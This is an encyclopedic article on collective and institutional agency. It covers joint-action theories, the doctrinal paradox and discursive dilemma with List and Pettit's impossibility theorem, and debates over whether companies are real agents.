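# Collective and institutional agency: how companies, bureaucracies and markets act without a single mind

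## What does it take for a group to act?

Collective agency is the capacity of several people to act together. Institutional agency is the capacity of an organised body, such as a company, a court, a church or a state, to act in its own right. People take both for granted when they say that a firm sued a rival, a government broke a treaty or the market punished a currency. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and sociologists disagree about which of these sentences describe a real agent and which are only shorthand for what individual people do. The answer matters in practice because courts and governments assign debts, rights and blame to such bodies.

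In one well-studied case, the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins followed the bridge crew of the USS Palau, an American helicopter carrier, as they navigated it through San Diego harbour. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe the routine he recorded. About every three minutes, a team of up to ten people works out where the ship is. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through a device that gives a compass bearing for each. They call the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who logs them and repeats them aloud to a plotter, who draws three lines on the chart. The ship lies in the small triangle where the lines cross. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water. The senior members know most of these jobs from experience, but nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment.

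Then a mechanical breakdown disabled the team's gyrocompass, and the sailors had to do extra arithmetic before they could plot the bearings. Hutchins (1991) reported in *Organizing Work by Adaptation* that, after a rather chaotic search through different ways of doing and sharing this arithmetic, they settled into a stable new routine, much like one that a good designer would have drawn up. They had thought through some of it, but the new division of labour arose without reflection, as each sailor adapted to what looked like a local problem. Hutchins concluded that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself before it was discovered by any of the participants".

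"Discovered" is an odd word to use, because discovering is something minds do, and the only minds on the bridge were the sailors'. None of them had the whole solution when the team first used it. Either the word is a figure of speech, or a team can find something out before its members do. Choosing between these readings requires a definition of an agent that does not assume a human body and brain.

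### Three conditions

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a definition of an agent that many writers on groups share. An agent has states that represent its environment, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on its environment to pursue those goals in light of its representations. List's example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. Both the belief and the desire are needed to explain why the person goes to the kitchen.

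A very simple machine can meet the same conditions. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes a robot whose one goal is to keep the objects on a table upright. Its receptors scan the table for fallen objects. When a bottle falls, the robot adjusts its wheels, grips and levers to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction, and sets it upright. It can also fail in the two ways that agents fail. Bad lighting may cause it to misrepresent the bottle's position, or it may represent the position correctly and still knock the bottle off the edge.

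Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably turns to follow the sun. The sunflower has something like a purpose, but it responds to only one kind of change, the angle of the light. It lacks the flexibility of an agent, which must be able to reach its goal by different means as circumstances change.

In a company such as an airline, booking records and cost forecasts represent the state of the business, and the budget and the targets the board has approved set goals. When the records show that a route is filling up, staff add flights; when fuel prices rise, they raise fares or drop the route. The same goal leads to different behaviour as the records change, as it does for the robot with its bottles. The airline therefore appears to meet all three conditions, although its representations are in databases and reports and it can act only through its employees. Some philosophers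 reply that the real beliefs and goals here are those of managers and shareholders, and the dispute over whether group agents are real is largely about whether that reply is correct.

### One effect, one action, one agent

Most gatherings of people are unlike an airline. We can distinguish three levels of group, depending on whether the members produce one effect, perform one action or make up one agent.

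A competitive market belongs to the lowest level. Each seller trims prices to keep customers, and together they push the price down towards cost, though none of them wanted that outcome or had to intend it. This is aggregate agency, in which many separate actions produce one effect.

The middle level is joint agency, in which people perform a single action with a shared goal. Pettit's example is a group of strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but none can or will do it alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain, and everyone can see that if someone starts, enough others will join. So they form the chain and bring the child out. Unlike the sellers who lower the price, the strangers are acting together.

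Companies, churches and clubs are at the top. They also have to settle which purposes to pursue, in what order, and how to handle them when conditions change. A body that can do this reliably is a group agent, meaning an organised collective that meets the conditions for agency in its own right.

### What acting together consists of

Philosophers have put most of their effort into the middle level, and three accounts dominate the discussion.

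Michael Bratman explains joint action in terms of the ordinary plans of individuals. In a 1992 paper he imagines two people who intend to paint a house together. Each must be committed to the joint project, respond to what the other intends and does, and be ready to support the other's efforts. Their detailed plans must also mesh. If one means to paint the house red and the other blue, and both know it, they are not cooperating in Bratman's sense even if the house somehow gets painted. The plans need not be identical. If one cares only that the paint is cheap and the other only about which shop it comes from, they can buy cheap paint at that shop. The account's appeal is that it needs no kind of mental state that a solitary planner lacks. Stephen Butterfill objects that its conditions are too strict, because very young children cooperate before they understand other minds. Natalie Gold and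 Robert Sugden object that the conditions in accounts of this type are too weak. In many simple games each player merely picks the best reply to what the others are doing, and under such accounts that would have to count as acting together.

John Searle argued in 1990 that collective intentions can't be reduced to individual ones. He compared two groups running for the same shelter. Picnickers in a park run because it has started to rain, each for his own sake, while dancers make the same movements because their choreography calls for it. The two scenes could look identical, but Searle holds that each dancer has a "we-intention", an intention of the form "we are doing this", which no set of intentions of the form "I am doing this" can amount to. He supports this with a case of business graduates who each pursue their own profit, believing that this will benefit humanity and that the others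 are doing the same. Their individual intentions and beliefs match, but they are acting together only if they have made a pact to help humanity this way. We-intentions still exist only in individual heads, and a person could have one while wrong about whether anybody else was taking part. The weakness of the account is that it treats the we-intention as primitive and so doesn't explain what it consists of.

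Margaret Gilbert starts from what the participants owe each other. Suppose two people have agreed to go for a walk together and one turns off down a side street without a word. The other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this entitlement by a joint commitment, which the two create by openly expressing their readiness to commit and which neither can cancel alone. She calls people bound in this way a plural subject. Meshing plans and we-intentions, on which the other two accounts rely, do not give anyone the standing to rebuke a deserter. Christopher McMahon accepts that people behave as Gilbert describes, but he thinks they do so because they recognise, in practice, an informal authority to decide for the group.

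### Why acting together is not enough

Even if one of these accounts is right about the bathers, Pettit argues, the group that saved the child is not a further agent in addition to its members, because it has no "plan for making plans". It is organised only for this rescue. Nothing about that organisation settles what the group would have done if there had been a life raft on the sand, or if its members had been hiking and the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would come up with.

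A company has procedures that fix, within limits, how its goals and its picture of the world change with circumstances, and these procedures stay in place when the staff changes. List likewise distinguishes group agency from joint action. In his view, workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good act together, but the agents remain the individual workers and villagers. A group agent often depends on joint action, because a board or a work crew has to act jointly for the company to do anything, but joint action alone does not make a group an agent.

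By this test, the Palau's navigation team does much better than the bathers. It had standing roles, a chart that represented the ship's position, and a goal that it kept meeting after it lost the instrument its usual method relied on. The Navy set that goal, but this doesn't disqualify the team, since the robot's builders set the robot's goal too. However, the team could only vary how it worked out the ship's position. It had no procedure for adopting another purpose, so one could reasonably regard it as a working part of a larger agent, the ship or the Navy, rather than an agent on its own.

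A colony of ants or a hive of bees keeps itself going through changes in food, nesting sites and enemies, and Pettit is willing to count it as an agent made of smaller agents. In his view, human groups differ in how their members come to do their part. Ants follow more or less mechanical programmes, and a flock of birds may need only that each bird tends to move towards food and stay near its neighbours. People contribute through actions for which others can ask them to answer, so a human group agent needs its members to go along with it intentionally. For Pettit, members can meet this condition by contributing knowingly, even if they don't aim to further the group's purposes. A climber who foresees that a climb will endanger her health, and climbs anyway, endangers it knowingly without aiming to, and a clerk who works only for the wage can contribute to a company's purposes in the same weak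 sense. Someone who takes a job because the alternative is starvation also takes part intentionally, though not voluntarily.

The arrangement that members go along with must also tell them the group's purposes and beliefs. In the simplest arrangement, which Pettit takes from the seventeenth-century political philosopher Thomas Hobbes, the members authorise one person to speak for all of them. That person states the group's goals and the beliefs it will act on, changes both when necessary and assigns the tasks. Because the members have agreed to act on these statements, stating a goal or belief makes it the group's, whereas a journalist's report on the group would be right only if it matched attitudes the group already had. A group without such a spokesperson has to construct its view from the views of many members, for example by voting, which is far harder than it looks.

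### Telling an agent from the outside

Nobody can inspect a company's beliefs directly, so in practice the evidence comes from its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this into a general method, which he called the intentional stance. It means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires, working out what it ought to do given those, and predicting that it will do it. This works very well for a person or a complex animal. It doesn't help with the solar system or a volcano, which are better predicted from physical laws and causes, an approach called the physical stance. In a passage that List quotes, Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system.

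Social scientists routinely take this stance towards organisations. Economists model firms as profit maximisers, and international relations theorists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as two players in a game. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Ascribing beliefs and goals to a group of pedestrians who happen to be on the same street brings no comparable benefit.

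There are two views of what such success establishes. Interpretivists hold that an agent is simply anything that others can successfully interpret as one, and Deborah Tollefsen has defended group agency on this basis. List prefers a realist view, on which being an agent means actually having representations, goals and the capacity to act on them, and successful interpretation is only good evidence of these. The two views lead to different conclusions if the evidence can mislead. An analyst might predict a firm's every move by supposing that it wants to drive a rival out of business, even though no plan, target or record in the firm concerns the rival and the pattern comes from the unconnected habits of its branch managers. An interpretivist has to say that the firm has that goal, at least while the predictions hold up, whereas a realist can say that the analyst has been lucky. List thinks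 that suitably organised collectives qualify as agents on either view, so the choice between them matters most for loosely organised bodies, where prediction may succeed without any matching structure inside.

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent*, Pettit distinguishes between evidence of how a system deals with its impersonal surroundings and evidence of how it deals with other agents. Both can bear on whether a human being is an agent, but he argues that for a group only the second kind can settle the matter in practice, and that the groups people recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments. On that criterion, a company's signature on a loan agreement and its conduct when the repayment falls due are better evidence of agency than its sales figures.

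### Made of people, but not identical with them

This account of agency draws on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. The belief that there is tea in the kitchen is whatever state results from seeing the tin on the shelf and, combined with a wish for tea, leads someone to go to the kitchen. A shop's stock record plays a similar role because it results from counting the shelves and, combined with a sales target, leads to a new order. If that is all a belief is, then brains, circuits and offices can all in principle have beliefs, and List accordingly describes agency as having biological, electronic and social "hardware". Many people who accept this for beliefs and goals are reluctant to extend it to consciousness, which does not appear in any of the three conditions.

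The other idea, supervenience, explains how a group can be an agent without existing independently of its members. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The picture on a screen supervenes on its pixels because the picture cannot change unless at least one pixel does. In the same way, a company cannot act unless some of its members act, and what the members do, given the rules that organise them, determines what the company does. This relation is tighter than cause and effect. Parents help to cause the adult their child becomes, but that adult may do something new without any change in the parents.

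List argues that a group's attitudes need not be just its members' attitudes under another name. The members' attitudes together may determine the group's attitudes, even though the group's view on a particular question depends on more than what the members think about that question. In extreme cases, a group may hold a view that none of its members holds. Majority voting on connected questions is enough for the group's attitudes to start diverging from its members'.

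## How can a group hold a view its members reject?

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable if and only if the contract was valid and his conduct breached it. Judge 1 thinks the contract was valid but the defendant did not breach it. Judge 2 thinks the defendant's conduct would have breached the contract, but the contract was invalid. Judge 3 thinks the contract was valid and the defendant breached it.

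| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant wins two to one if the court counts votes on the outcome, but loses if it counts votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results. The American legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this conflict, now known as the doctrinal paradox. In *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986), they had already argued that a court decides consistently from case to case if each of its judges does, but that coherent judges do not so simply produce coherent law. In *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993), they held that neither way of counting is always better. They objected to courts deciding cases by a voting method that nobody had deliberately chosen. They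 wanted the judges to discuss which method suited the case, considering for instance whether the outcome or the reasons mattered more, and then to hold a "metavote" on the method.

The paradox is not specific to law. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) restates it for any two propositions, p and q.

| Proposition | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
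| p | accepts | accepts | rejects | 2 of 3 |
| q | accepts | rejects | accepts | 2 of 3 |
| p and q | accepts | rejects | rejects | 1 of 3 |
| not (p and q) | rejects | accepts | accepts | 2 of 3 |

Each person's judgments are consistent, but the majority's are not. Persons 1 and 2 form the majority for p, and persons 1 and 3 form the majority for q. Only person 1 is in both majorities, so "p and q" gets only one vote.

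The gap between a group's view and its members' views can be wider when the decision rests on three premises. List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company whose workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. The workers have agreed to buy it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
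|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every employee opposes giving up the pay rise. Yet each premise has a two-to-one majority, so if the company votes on the premises and accepts the conclusion that follows, it gives up the rise.

List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on each question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. The questions may come up at different meetings. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes affect which answer would be consistent, whatever a majority now thinks about the cuts. *On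 the many as one*, a reply to Kornhauser and Sager, points out that nobody expects the buyers and sellers in a market to act with one mind. But a party is expected to have consistent policies, so it cannot easily promise lower taxes and more defence spending while refusing to cut anything else.

### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and some other rule would do better. List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules fails in the same way. They consider rules that take every member's judgments on a list of connected propositions and produce the group's judgments on the same list, which must contain at least the four propositions in the p and q table. They assume that each member's judgments have three properties, and they ask for the same three in the group's judgments:

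- Completeness: for every proposition on the list, one accepts either it or its negation.
- Consistency: one never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- Deductive closure: one accepts every proposition on the list that follows logically from others one accepts.

They then set three conditions on the rule itself:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's judgments have the three properties above.
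- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their judgments with each other, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem is that no rule for two or more people can satisfy all of this.

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters matters. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or neither. In the p and q table, p, q and "not (p and q)" each have exactly two supporters, so the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it must infer "p and q" from p and q, which contradicts the third proposition. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it hasn't accepted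 the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which the group hasn't accepted. Either way, the group breaks one of the conditions.

The argument extends to larger odd-numbered groups if we add people in pairs, one who accepts p and q and one who rejects both, which keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, if half the members accept "p and q" and half reject it, the group must accept both that proposition and its negation, or neither. Since the proof doesn't assume majority voting, it also rules out a two-thirds threshold, a unanimity requirement and even a rule by which the minority wins.

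Many organisations give some members more say than others, but dropping anonymity in this way does little to solve the problem. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, showed that if a rule keeps universal domain and systematicity and always gives complete and consistent judgments, the group must either adopt one particular member's judgments whatever the others think (a dictatorship) or adopt the opposite of all that member's judgments (an inverse dictatorship). For p and q, an inverse dictatorship fails because a member who accepts p and rejects q would give the group "not p", q, and "p and q", which are inconsistent.

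Dietrich and List also replaced systematicity with a weaker condition, independence. The group's judgment on each proposition must still depend only on members' judgments on that proposition, but the rule may differ from one proposition to another. They added a requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept. Dictatorship is again the only rule that meets the conditions, but this result requires propositions more tightly connected than p, q and "p and q". With just those three, a court could treat each as true if every judge accepts it and as false otherwise. Its judgments would always be consistent, because all the judges accept "p and q" exactly when all accept p and all accept q. However, a single dissenter could commit the court to denying p.

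Rankings of three or more options, written as judgments such as "x is better than y", are connected tightly enough for the second result to apply. The result then becomes the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under similar conditions, only a dictatorship can turn every combination of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.

### How often majorities contradict themselves

The theorem shows that collective inconsistency is possible, but not how likely it is. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2001) uses a simple model to calculate the probability. A person with consistent views can accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither, so three people can combine their views in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. The majority contradicts itself only when one person accepts both propositions, another only p and the third only q, which can happen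 in six ways. If the four sets of judgments are equally likely and people judge independently, the chance is 6 in 64, or 9.4%.

In larger groups, the chance that majorities accept p and accept q but reject "p and q" rises towards 25%. About a quarter of the members will accept both propositions, so the majority is almost certain to reject "p and q". The chance that majorities accept p and accept q is one half times one half.

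People's opinions are hardly ever spread so evenly, and a small departure from equal likelihood changes the picture for large groups. List calculated the chance of a contradiction for several distributions:

| Chance that a member accepts both / only p / only q / neither | 3 people | 101 people | 1,001 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 26% / 25% / 25% / 24% | 9.8% | 33.6% | 54.3% |
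| 24% / 27% / 25% / 24% | 9.7% | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 0.1% |

If each member has a better than even chance of accepting p, and of accepting q, but a less than even chance of accepting both, then a contradiction becomes practically certain as the group grows. If one of these chances is clearly on the other side of one half, the probability of a contradiction falls toward zero instead.

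Fairly good judges can be more prone to the paradox than very good ones. Suppose p and q are both true, and each member has the same probability of being right about each, independently. If that probability is above 50% but below about 71% (the square root of one half), most members get each premise right but fewer than half get both right, and a large group will almost certainly contradict itself. Adding premises raises the upper threshold. With ten true premises, members must be right about each one more than 93% of the time to avoid the paradox.

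In List's model, everybody draws their views from the same distribution. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let members' underlying opinions differ and depend on each other in any way, while the random noise in their votes stays independent. They found that the highest chance of a contradiction across all such arrangements of opinions is zero, falls towards zero as the group grows, or stays above some fixed level however large the group becomes. The result depends on the range of opinions the members might have.

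None of this shows how often real groups run into the problem. Liu and Xia point out that data are scarce because the classic examples, such as courts, decide rarely and often in private. One real case is Arizona v. Fulminante, in which a majority of the United States Supreme Court accepted each of the two grounds for a retrial, although most justices opposed a retrial when they reasoned through the whole case individually.

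### Ways out, and what they cost

No rule satisfies all the conditions, so a consistent group must give one of them up. Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, because the group's conclusion no longer depends on the votes on the conclusion itself. The group then has reasons for its decision that a majority supports. However, this method can commit the employees to a sacrifice that none of them wants to make, and it assumes that everybody agrees which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit note that some people would rather settle a compound question first and let the answer shape their view of its parts.

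Premise voting also rewards insincerity. Judge 1 believes the contract was valid but the defendant should win. If he votes honestly, the defendant loses. If he says the contract was invalid, only Judge 3 still finds a valid contract, and the defendant wins.

A vote on the conclusion alone removes that temptation, because a judge who cares about the verdict can't do better than vote for the verdict he favours. But the court then has no reasons of its own to publish. If it also rules on the premises, it has to contradict the majority's view on at least one of them.

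The two methods also differ in accuracy. Suppose three people are each right about each of two premises 60% of the time. If both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right conclusion about 42% of the time and conclusion voting about 30%. If both are false, conclusion voting is right about 93% of the time and premise voting about 88%, partly because people who are wrong about one premise can still reach the right conclusion. List, drawing on work by Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, showed that premise voting is at least as good as conclusion voting at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. So a court that fears finding an innocent party liable has some reason to vote on the outcome, while a body that has to justify its decisions has reason to vote on the premises.

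A group can also take questions one at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding, as the party with its tax cut might. The result then depends on the order. If the three judges vote on the contract and then on the breach, they must find the defendant liable. If they vote on liability first, they find him not liable. If they next vote that the contract was valid, they must hold that there was no breach, although two of them think there was. If they instead vote next that there was a breach, they must hold that the contract was invalid. Each order gives a consistent set of judgments, but whoever sets the agenda can choose among the three sets. Judge 1 can also still gain by voting insincerely at an early stage.

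The last of the main methods chooses the consistent set of judgments closest to what the members think, meaning the set that contradicts the fewest of their individual answers. In the employees' case, this avoids a conclusion they all reject. Accepting all three premises and giving up the pay rise contradicts six of their twelve answers, while adopting any one employee's judgments contradicts only four. The group therefore keeps its pay rise, but it has to deny one premise that a majority accepts.

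The method doesn't determine which premise to deny, because the employees' three sets of judgments tie. The judges' three sets also tie, but theirs include both verdicts. The result depends too on which questions are listed. If the judges are then asked whether the defendant must pay damages, and each gives the same answer as on liability, the tie breaks in the defendant's favour, even though no judge has changed their mind. Judge 1 can also break the original tie for the defendant by pretending to think the contract invalid.

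Majority voting alone won't produce contradictions if the members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the group then adopts the judgments of the person in the middle. Other groups let their directors resolve conflicts, which gives up anonymity, or require large majorities, which gives up completeness. With three propositions, a threshold of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but a group that decides only when nearly everyone agrees may leave many questions undecided.

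### What the group's view depends on

Three employees at a second company reject all three premises. Like the three employees at the first company, they all oppose giving up the pay rise. If both companies vote on the premises, the first gives up the pay rise and the second keeps it. So the employees' views on the pay rise do not determine their company's view on it.

This is compatible with supervenience, because the two sets of employees differ in what they think about the premises. List and Pettit call this kind of dependence holistic supervenience. Members' judgments on all the connected questions together fix the group's judgments, but their judgments on one question need not fix the group's judgment on that question.

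A group's view also depends on how the group is organised. If the first company voted on the conclusion, the same twelve answers would lead it to keep the rise. If a group treats its earlier decisions as binding, its current view may depend on votes by people who have since left.

So the statement "the company believes the sacrifice is worth making" cannot just summarise what most of the company's members believe. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, explains why this matters to Pettit. If a group's attitudes merely summarised its members' attitudes, treating the group as a further subject would count the same attitudes twice. Roth adds that the dilemma does not by itself prove that group agents exist, because another argument must first show that we have to ascribe attitudes to groups at all. One possible practical argument is that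 people who pursue a goal together will not achieve it unless they keep the group's judgments consistent.

### Does the theorem describe real groups?

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the theorem has much less to do with real organisations than List and Pettit suppose. They are criticising List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency*, which uses a version of the theorem to argue that group agents are relatively autonomous and that we have little chance of following what they do if we describe only their individual members. As Alexander and Morley reconstruct the argument, most groups satisfy universal domain and have consistent, complete views, so they must violate anonymity or systematicity, and a group that violates systematicity can't be explained through its members.

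Alexander and Morley reply that the conditions do not accurately describe how groups deliberate, and that most are not standards groups ought to meet. They grant only that groups should aim for consistency. Their evidence comes mainly from the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules companies in over a hundred countries follow. They draw on interviews with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor.

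Two people had picked the board's first fourteen members, largely for being "of like mind", so the members didn't hold every possible combination of views. The board's judgments weren't always consistent either. It withdrew a proposed standard after critics noticed that the standard's definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own framework, but it kept a very similar definition in another standard. Members didn't have equal influence. Those who favoured valuing assets at current market prices had forceful personalities, and some had the advantage of arguing in their native language. Some members also wrote passages for the staff who drafted the proposals, although the rules were meant to keep drafting and voting separate.

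The board's predecessor committed the clearest breach of systematicity. In 1995 it had three years to produce a set of core standards, or the international body of securities regulators would endorse none of its standards. It copied most of its standard on financial instruments from an American one and approved it with little discussion of the content. The members voted as they did because they wanted the organisation to survive, so their wants and fears can explain the decision.

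Part of this evidence fits the theorem well. The theorem implies that when members disagree in certain ways, a group can hold complete and consistent views on connected questions only by breaking at least one of the other conditions. Groups that break these conditions are therefore not counterexamples. Dietrich and List treat such theorems as a guide to which conditions a group must relax, and do not claim that real groups meet them all.

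Alexander and Morley have a stronger case when they deny that breaking systematicity makes a group inexplicable through its members. In List and Pettit's own example, the company gives up the pay rise because three people answered three questions in a certain way and had agreed to follow the majority on each, which fully explains the decision. List and Pettit are left with the more modest claim that predicting the decision requires knowing the voting rule and all the answers. Asking the employees, even all of them, about the pay rise itself will give the wrong prediction.

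Selecting like-minded members also weakens the case for universal domain, but only in part. The board later split into two camps, which some members called "space cadets" and "dinosaurs". If everyone in each camp had voted alike, the larger camp would have won every majority vote, and the board's judgments would have been as consistent as that camp's. List and Pettit answer that a group can't rely on this happening, because even experts with no conflict of interest go on disagreeing in ways that fit no tidy pattern. Alexander and Morley reply that a body with a narrow remit doesn't need a procedure for opinions its members could never plausibly hold. That seems right for extreme opinions, but the paradox can arise with only three reasonable people who disagree about two premises.

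Alexander and Morley quote a 2012 discussion of *Group Agency* in which Smith questioned why this one impossibility deserved so much technical attention, when many other things could defeat the case that group agents are real. The best answer is that an agent has to act on its judgments, and a body that holds both that a device is worth buying and that it isn't cannot act on either. If groups could form their views only question by question, they would keep running into such contradictions or would have to hand all their judgments to one person. They can avoid both outcomes by letting the group's answer to one question depend on members' answers to others. The theorem does not address other objections, such as the view that only brains can have beliefs.

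## Is a company an agent, or a way of talking about people?

If a newspaper reported that an airline wants to drive a rival off a route, many philosophers would accept the report but deny that the airline itself wants anything. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, sorts these philosophers by their reasons. Some take the report as a metaphor. Some think the company's name stands in for particular people who want this, perhaps the chief executive. Others think a good theory of society doesn't need group agents. Pettit rejects all of these views and holds that some groups really are agents.

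### One voice for many people

The view that a group acts only through someone else goes back at least to 1651, when Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, defined a person as anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of someone or something he represents. A lawyer who signs a contract for a client, within the authority the client gave him, binds the client as if the client had signed. Hobbes applied this to groups in three steps:

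1. A crowd of people is naturally many, not one.
2. It becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative to speak and act for them.
3. The members remain as many as before, so the oneness lies in the representative.

In his words, "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" that makes the person one.

On this account, something needs no abilities to be represented. An overseer can represent a bridge and obtain money for its upkeep, as long as the bridge's owner or governor has authorized him. So the fact that people sign contracts in a company's name doesn't show that the company is any more of an agent than the bridge.

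The representative may also be an assembly, and then the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. Hobbes reasons that each vote against cancels a vote in favour, and the votes left over are the assembly's only voice. He saw that an evenly split assembly is often "mute", and that one in which every member has a veto may be mute when it most needs to decide, as in war.

List and Pettit reply that an assembly can contradict itself even if it always reaches a decision. Subtracting the minority's votes from the majority's works for one question at a time, but on connected questions it can lead to the discursive dilemma, where the majority's answers contradict each other even though each member's answers are consistent. Authorising a simple majority to speak for the members therefore doesn't ensure that the assembly's positions will be consistent.

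This reply doesn't apply to a group with a single spokesman. If the owner of a small firm decides everything, the firm's views are as consistent as his, and a description of him and the people who obey him fully describes the firm. Townsend (2013) reports in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* that Pettit calls realism about such groups redundant, because it adds nothing to what we can say about individuals. A company run by a board, several committees and a few hundred managers is a harder case.

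### How a vote becomes a company's decision

In a 1979 article and a 1984 book, the philosopher Peter French tried to show how the acts of individuals in a company become acts of the company. His answer was the corporate internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of posts and powers, together with rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. Some of these rules concern procedure, such as who may decide what and by what vote. Others concern policy, meaning the company's settled aims and its beliefs about how to pursue them.

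French imagined three executives of the oil company Gulf deciding whether it should join a uranium cartel. Junior staff have sent them reports, cost estimates and legal opinions. Each document has passed through several people, which has largely diluted its author's private reasons. The executives vote to join. Because Gulf's procedures authorise them to settle this matter by voting, the same event is both three people voting and the company making a decision.

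This shows only that the company decided something. French used company policy to show that it decided for its own reasons. If joining the cartel carries out an established policy, such as securing the company's position in the energy business, then the company joined because it had that aim and believed that joining would serve it. One executive may have voted yes in the hope of promotion and another because of a bribe, but neither motive is the company's reason. Whatever does something intentionally is an agent, the argument goes, and some true descriptions of events say that a company did something intentionally, so some companies are agents.

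Organization charts are often poor guides to how companies decide. Two directors may settle a matter over lunch and leave the board to approve it. One could redraw the chart to include the lunches, but if it included everything people actually did, one could no longer use it to tell the company's decisions from cases where employees broke the rules.

It is also open to challenge whether a company is an agent just because we can truly describe it as deciding something. A vote can count as the company's decision because people follow a rule that says so. That makes "Gulf decided to join" true, but it leaves open whether anyone besides the executives and their colleagues did anything.

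### People in roles, and people under contract

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, has worked out in detail how such sentences could be true even if only individuals act. "We lifted the piano" can mean that each of us lifted it, perhaps on different days, or that there was one lifting to which each of us contributed. The second reading requires one event with several agents, but it doesn't require the group to be an agent too.

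Ludwig extends this to institutions through roles. Suppose a bank's spokeswoman announces a merger. Only she speaks, but her words count as the bank's announcement because people accept rules that give this power to whoever holds her post. The others contribute by keeping those rules in force and authorising her to speak. Ludwig calls this proxy agency. His account also helps explain how "Congress passed the bill" can be true although many members voted against it. The losing side took part in a vote whose result, under rules its members accept, counts as passing the bill.

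Institutions also outlive their members, so a court can overrule a judgment it gave fifty years ago without any judge changing his mind. On an account like Ludwig's, the court's name refers to whoever holds the office of judge at the time, so "the court overruled its own judgment" describes two sets of people linked by an office.

This approach works best for acts that people perform in a particular role. It can also explain the case of the employees whose company gives up a pay rise they all want to keep, because they accepted a rule under which their votes on the premises settle the matter. It has more trouble with standing attitudes that nobody holds. An airline may keep pricing a route by a forecast that a former employee wrote into its software and that no current employee remembers. The forecast guides what the airline does, much as a belief would, but it is hard to name the people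 whose belief it is.

An individualist can answer with John Searle's distinction between kinds of intentionality, the property of being about something. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle separates a thirsty person, who really wants water, from a "thirsty" lawn, which only behaves as if it did. In a third case, words on a page really mean something, but only because people use them to mean it. The airline's forecast seems closer to the words than to the lawn, so the individualist can accept that the company's records have meaning while denying that the company believes them.

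A functionalist will reply that a state is a belief if it functions as one, whoever wrote it down. This makes the argument about companies an argument about minds in general. Functionalism can be used to argue that companies have beliefs, but doubts about group minds can also be used to argue against functionalism. Roth notes that Ned Block used the implausibility of ascribing certain mental states to groups as a reason to reject it.

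Michael Jensen and William Meckling made an economic version of the individualist case in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). They argued that a firm is a legal fiction that links many contracts between owners, managers, lenders, workers, suppliers and customers. They thought asking what a firm wants was a mistake, similar to supposing that the wheat market has motives, which nobody does.

Their explanation of waste shows how the approach works. A manager who owns the whole firm and spends $1,000 of its money on a grander office loses $1,000. If he sells 40% of the shares, the same office costs him only $600, so he has more reason to buy it. Investors can foresee this and will pay less for the shares. He may then accept audits or limits on his spending, because they raise the price he gets. This explains the waste, the share price and the audits by what individuals want and expect, without assuming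 that the firm has aims of its own.

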